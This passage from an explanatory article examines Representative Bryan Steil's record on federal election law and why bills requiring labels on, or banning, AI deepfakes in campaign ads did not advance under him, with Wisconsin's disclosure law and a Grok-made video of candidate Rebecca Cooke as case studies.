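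Several ads from the 2026 election cycle, described by Axios, show how hard it is to decide which uses of AI to regulate. Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, used AI to strengthen the voice of a supporter whose vocal cords had been damaged by throat cancer. Nobody was deceived about the endorsement, yet Morelle's bill might well require a label. An ad in Kentucky showed Representative Thomas Massie checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. It was billed as satire, so under Johnson's bill a judge might have to decide in the middle of a campaign whether it qualified. The Senate Republicans' fake video of Chuck Schumer showed him reciting his own comments that had appeared in print, but it could still fall under Johnson's ban if viewers believed he had made them on camera.

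Another ad in the same Kentucky race is the best case for requiring a label. It used AI, apparently without disclosing it, to show Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, fleeing a Trump rally and abandoning Trump in a wartime foxhole. The sponsor could have kept its metaphor and added a label saying the footage was fake. But even Lindenbaum and Broussard, who favoured legislation, conceded that a "rogue actor" was unlikely to obey a disclaimer rule.

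Steil did not object to campaign disclosure in general. At the 2023 hearing he promoted a provision to end the last paper filing with the FEC, saying it would promote transparency and make filing more efficient. Cooksey told the committee that all its members, including Steil and Morelle, had cosponsored legislation to make permanent the FEC's system of standard fines for basic reporting violations. The committee later advanced a bill requiring disclosure of all political donations and considered bipartisan administrative changes at the FEC, according to Traders Union's *House Administration Committee advances election finance transparency, security bills*. These measures concern money, so they don't commit Steil to supporting a label on content, but they make it unlikely that he left Morelle's bill alone because he dislikes disclosure in general.

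Morelle will probably get to try again. Democrats have now won the House, and he told Axios in May 2026 that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority if they did. As the committee's senior Democrat, he is the natural successor to Steil. He will have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it.

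## Did his preference for state-run elections extend to AI?

Steil often said that states should run elections, but no known statement of his gives this as the reason he did not act on the federal AI bills. That explanation also does not fit his record well. His preference was about how states register voters and count ballots, and even there he was proposing national requirements by 2026. He was always willing to rewrite federal campaign finance law, where an AI disclosure rule would belong. In 2025 he also voted for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their own AI laws.

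### The ACE Act's "federalist approach"

Steil introduced the American Confidence in Elections (ACE) Act in July 2023. In a Washington Examiner op-ed published at the time, *The ACE Act will strengthen America's democracy* (2023), he called the bill a "conservative, federalist approach" that would keep states primarily in control of elections.

This mostly meant giving states advice and information. Advisory boards of state and local officials would have written "voluntary considerations" on subjects such as mail voting, voter rolls and audits, which each state could adopt or ignore. Federal agencies would have shared records that help officials remove dead people and noncitizens from the rolls. In January 2024 Steil and Laurel Lee, who chaired the elections subcommittee, followed with a model bill for state legislatures. Steil said then that he was "committed to maintaining our federalist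 approach", according to the Committee on House Administration. The ACE Act set much stricter rules for Washington, D.C., because it is not a state and Congress has direct authority over it. The city would have had to require photo ID and follow federal rules on early voting and ballot drop boxes.

In the findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4563* (2023), the sponsors wrote that the Constitution gives Congress a "purely secondary role" in elections, to be used "only in the direst of circumstances", and that Congress must never impose "burdensome, unfunded Federal mandates" on state and local officials.

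Steil overstated the bill's deference to states when he said it "does not tell states specifically what to do", a remark reported in the Washington Examiner's *GOP balances election integrity and states rights in House voting bill*. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4563, the American Confidence in Elections (ACE) Act* (2023) describes a 30% cut in certain federal election grants where noncitizens may vote in local elections, and a bar on using federal funds to run federal elections in states that let certain third parties collect ballots. Those provisions put financial pressure on states, but the bill also directly required voters who asked for a mail ballot other than in person to supply identification. Steil acknowledged the mandates to the Washington Examiner but said they were for "egregious" state laws.

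The bill's campaign finance title had little to do with federalism. It would have repealed the limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, extended the ban on foreign money to ballot measures, and restricted federal agencies from releasing the names of donors to nonprofits. Congress already regulates campaign money in federal races, so Steil's proposals would not have taken power from the states. Requiring an AI label on ads for congressional candidates would not do so either.

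The committee approved the bill 8–4 two days after its introduction, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4563* (2023), which lists 131 cosponsors, all Republicans. The committee did not formally report it to the House until 3 January 2025, the last day of that Congress, and it lapsed without a floor vote.

### National requirements in 2026

The move towards national requirements had begun before then. In May 2024 Steil's committee advanced the SAVE Act, which would have required proof of citizenship to register to vote, and the House passed it in July, according to Roll Call's *Election oversight continues to dominate, divide House Administration panel*. In 2026 Steil promoted three broader measures:

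| Bill | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAVE America Act | Proof of citizenship to register; photo ID to vote | Passed the House 218–213 on 11 February; stalled in the Senate |
| Make Elections Great Again (MEGA) Act | The same two requirements, plus paper ballots, stricter upkeep of voter rolls and an election-day deadline for mail ballots to arrive; bans on universal mail voting, ranked-choice voting and ballot harvesting | Introduced on 30 January; no known markup |
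| Voter ID Act | Photo ID to vote; states may use federal grants to provide free IDs | Reached a markup in Steil's committee in June |

Steil managed the House debate on the SAVE America Act, according to the Committee on House Administration (2026). Senate Republicans ended an overnight standoff in August without passing it (Scripps News, *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act*, 2026). After the election, President Trump partly blamed that failure for the party's defeat.

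Steil's own bill, the MEGA Act, went furthest. "Let's clean up the whole system," he said at a February roundtable, according to The Washington Times (2026). The bill would ban ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference, in general elections for federal office. As of May, its last recorded action was a referral to a House subcommittee on 2 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Make Elections Great Again Act* (2026).

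The change is clearest on voter ID. In his 2023 op-ed, Steil wrote that 35 states required some form of identification at the polls and that "we should encourage more to follow". In June 2026 he said that 23 states required a valid photo ID, and he wanted Congress to require it in the rest for federal elections.

Committee Democrats called the 2026 legislation an "election takeover", and the libertarian Cato Institute also objected. In *SAVE Act Federal Power Grab Still Flunks Basic Civics Test*, it pointed out that the proposals would abolish all-mail voting systems popular in the West and that the MEGA Act would override Alaska's and Maine's choice to use ranked-choice voting. Issue One, a political reform group, said the bills would impose "sweeping, unfunded mandates" on state and local officials, something Steil and his cosponsors had written in 2023 that Congress must never do.

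In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Steil defended the MEGA Act by stressing that the Elections Clause also lets Congress change the states' rules "at any time". He argued that Congress now had to do so because voter confidence had fallen, illegal immigration had surged under President Biden, and 14 states did not require photo ID. The committee described the bill's provisions as "baseline requirements", meaning states would still run elections but would have to meet them.

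His legal point is sound for congressional elections. The Supreme Court has described the power as an "override" authority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority Over Elections* (2026) notes. The ACE Act's findings had also left room for Congress to fix "highly significant and substantial deficiencies". But the evidence of such a deficiency is thin. Noncitizens rarely vote illegally, and never in numbers large enough to decide a race, according to Stella's *Trump* (2026), an article for the Democratic-aligned outlet Democracy Docket. In 2024, Georgia's Republican secretary of state reported that an audit had found 20 noncitizens among 8.2 million registered voters. Steil had also changed his position on when Congress should step in, from "the direst of circumstances" to whenever reform would improve confidence.

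Someone who accepts national ballot rules to protect voter confidence can't easily reject a national label on AI ads just because states run elections. Steil could still have objected to a label on free speech grounds.

### Where AI stood on the agenda

Neither the ACE Act nor the MEGA Act has a section heading on AI, deepfakes or synthetic media. Two related ACE provisions would have limited the government's role in online speech. One would have kept unpaid internet communications from counting as campaign contributions or spending. The other would have abolished the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Department of Homeland Security had already closed in 2022, and barred funding for anything similar. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Make Elections Great Again Act* (2026) includes a section on reports to Congress about foreign and domestic threats to elections. Those reports could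 cover deepfakes, but the section would not regulate them.

Steil's committee heard about generative AI at a June 2023 hearing, before he introduced the ACE Act. Christy McCormick, who chaired the Election Assistance Commission, said that new social media platforms and generative AI tools were making voter education harder. Her testimony is in the Committee on House Administration's *American Confidence in Elections* (2024). Steil's opening statement that day was about how the commission and the states had spent federal grants.

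He gave far more attention to ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform. His inquiry began in 2023, when he asked whether ActBlue collected the security codes on donors' payment cards. He suspected that foreigners or "straw donors", people who give under someone else's name, could exploit weak checks. He later sought the Treasury's reports of suspicious transactions, and in 2024 the House passed a bill he had introduced to require security codes and ban donations by gift card. In September 2026 his committee and two others released their third joint staff report on ActBlue, according to the Committee on House Administration (2026).

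Roll Call reported that on one Wednesday in September 2024, the committee's Republicans planned to question six secretaries of state about election readiness and mark up the security-code bill, while Morelle, a Democrat, planned to host a separate meeting on AI and elections with leaders from the FEC and FCC.

In May 2026 Steil said at a markup that "our current campaign finance laws were not written for the digital age", referring to online donations. His main bill that day would have required campaigns to report every contribution, however small, and match each donor's name to the name on the credit card. In his prepared remarks, published by the Committee on House Administration, he described all seven bills on the agenda without mentioning AI. The bills covered foreign money, election security grants, FEC administration and notice of closed polling places, among other things.

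Morelle led the FEC administration bill with Lee, so Steil was willing to give committee time to a bill with a Democratic lead, at least when a Republican co-led it and the FEC had recommended the changes. Julie Johnson's deepfake bill had been pending for eight months by then. Steil's willingness to take up the FEC bill makes the absence of hers from the agenda a little more telling, though hers was far more contentious.

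Steil had another opportunity to discuss AI at a December 2024 hearing, where he addressed foreign interference. He said foreign disinformation campaigns "take advantage of First Amendment protections" to spread false narratives, and called this "a serious vulnerability", according to the Committee on House Administration. The remark was notable because he had said in 2022 that government should not police speech. But his opening statement did not mention AI, and the remedies he described concerned foreign donations.

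On 30 July 2026 Steil asked the acting director of national intelligence, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for classified briefings on noncitizen voting and foreign interference. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Requests Classified Briefings on Non-Citizen Voting and Foreign Interference* (2026) mentions voting machines but not AI. He asked the FBI "if and how" foreign actors interfere in elections, a question broad enough for officials to bring up deepfakes.

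Democrats did not always press the issue either. The Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Ranking Member Morelle Led Committee Dems in Daylong Fight* (2026) lists their amendments to the February 2026 voting legislation. Those amendments dealt with identification, registration, voter purges and stock trading by members of Congress, and none was specifically about AI.

### Wisconsin's law and the moratorium on state AI laws

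By then, Steil's home state of Wisconsin had its own AI disclosure law for political ads. The legislature passed it without opposition in either chamber, and Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, signed it in March 2024. Adam Neylon, the bill's Republican lead author in the Assembly, argued that AI could make it almost impossible to tell fact from fiction in ads.

The law covers audio and video that generative AI has substantially produced. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) requires an audio ad to include the words "Contains content generated by AI" at the beginning and end. A video must show a readable notice throughout every portion that contains AI material. An intentional violation is punishable by a penalty of up to $1,000. Broadcasters and online platforms are not liable for ads they merely carry. The state's ethics commission investigates complaints.

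The rule is modest and does not prohibit any deepfake that carries the required label. According to the law firm Stafford Rosenbaum's *Wisconsin’s New Regulation of AI and Deepfakes in Political Communications*, it applies to communications paid for by political committees and parties, not to posts by private citizens, and it leaves out still images and videos edited without AI. Someone who wanted states to take the lead on AI in campaigns could have cited it as a model, but Steil is not known to have commented on it.

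A year later, Steil voted for a bill that put laws like this at risk. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax cuts and spending changes, passed the House by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. It included a clause, added by the Energy and Commerce Committee, barring states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems.

The clause did not mention elections, and it was unclear whether it covered election deepfake laws. It exempted laws with criminal penalties and general laws that treat AI like other technology. Wisconsin's law fits neither exemption well, since it singles out AI and its penalty is civil. The state could have argued that it was regulating political ads rather than AI systems. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium and listed bans on deepfakes that mislead voters among the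 kinds of state law they wanted to protect.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, which left Wisconsin's law enforceable. The House then passed the Senate's version, again with Steil's vote, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

Steil therefore voted for the package both with and without the moratorium, so his votes are weak evidence of his view of the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the first version and later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no because it violated states' rights. Steil is not known to have raised that objection. Any concern he had for state authority over AI was not strong enough to make him oppose his party's main bill of the year.

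### The Cooke videos

A congressional race in western Wisconsin showed the limits of both state and federal law in August 2026. Derrick Van Orden, the Republican incumbent, had cosponsored the ACE and MEGA Acts. He used Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X, to make a video of a young woman who strongly resembled his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke. In the video, the woman calls herself "the Anointed One" and orders "peasants" to vote for her, saying the order comes from their "D.C. masters".

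Van Orden's campaign called the video satire and pointed to an AI disclaimer directly below it, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin’s Most Competitive Congressional Race* (2026). UpNorthNews' *Van Orden mocks state law against using AI deepfakes* reported that the disclaimer read "Made with Grok imaging" and that the images themselves had no label.

Federal law did not require a label. The ban on fraudulent misrepresentation probably did not apply either, because Van Orden posted the video on his own campaign's account and did not pretend that Cooke's campaign had released it. Even under Public Citizen's broader reading of the ban, a script this mocking would be hard to present as fraud. The FEC also had no quorum to rule on a complaint.

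Wisconsin's law appears to have two gaps. The first is that it depends on payment. Jodi Emerson, a Democratic legislator who cosponsored it, said the video was legal because it was not paid advertising, though she thought it broke the spirit of the law. That defence would not have applied if Van Orden's campaign had bought an ad to promote the video. According to Stafford Rosenbaum's analysis, a candidate's committee could also be liable for an unlabelled deepfake it posts online, although the platform could not, so Wisconsin Public Radio's report that the law does not restrict social media content was too broad.

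The second gap might have exempted even a paid ad. The chapter of state law that contains the AI rule defines a candidate as someone seeking "a state or local office", and a candidate committee as one authorised by such a candidate, so the rule seems not to cover congressional campaigns. The definition looks deliberate, because Wisconsin's separate chapter on prohibited election practices includes candidates for national office, according to FindLaw's *Wisconsin Statutes Elections (Ch. 5 to 12) § 12.01. Definitions* (2025). That chapter bans knowingly false statements about candidates, but federal appeals courts have struck down similar bans in Ohio and Minnesota on free speech grounds.

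Wisconsin's legislature could widen the definition, but federal law might preempt the change. The Federal Election Campaign Act supersedes state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have let states keep some rules that affect federal races, such as those against voting fraud, but an AI label on a federal candidate's ad is much more like the campaign disclosures that Congress already regulates. No known ruling settles the question for Wisconsin. Oregon may provide a test, since its secretary of state was investigating a former congressional candidate over AI videos on social media.

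A federal AI disclosure rule like Morelle's would remove the doubt about federal candidates. It would cover this video only if Congress applied it to unpaid posts. In that case, Van Orden could still have published the video, but his campaign would probably have had to put a clear notice in it instead of relying on small print underneath.

Cooke wanted more than a label and backed Johnson's proposed ban, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill probably would not prohibit this video, although Wisconsin Public Radio described it as prohibiting videos just like this one. The bill exempts satire, and Cooke would have to show that a reasonable viewer would believe she had really called voters peasants. She would have a much stronger case against a realistic fake of her admitting to a crime.

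Peter Loge, who directs a project on political ethics at George Washington University, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the real problem was a candidate making things up about an opponent, whatever the technology. Steil's 2022 remarks on political lies suggest a similar view. But Loge also warned that deepfakes lead voters to distrust everything they see, including what is true. Steil defended national rules on voter ID and citizenship as a way to restore public confidence in elections, but he is not known to have applied that argument to deepfakes.
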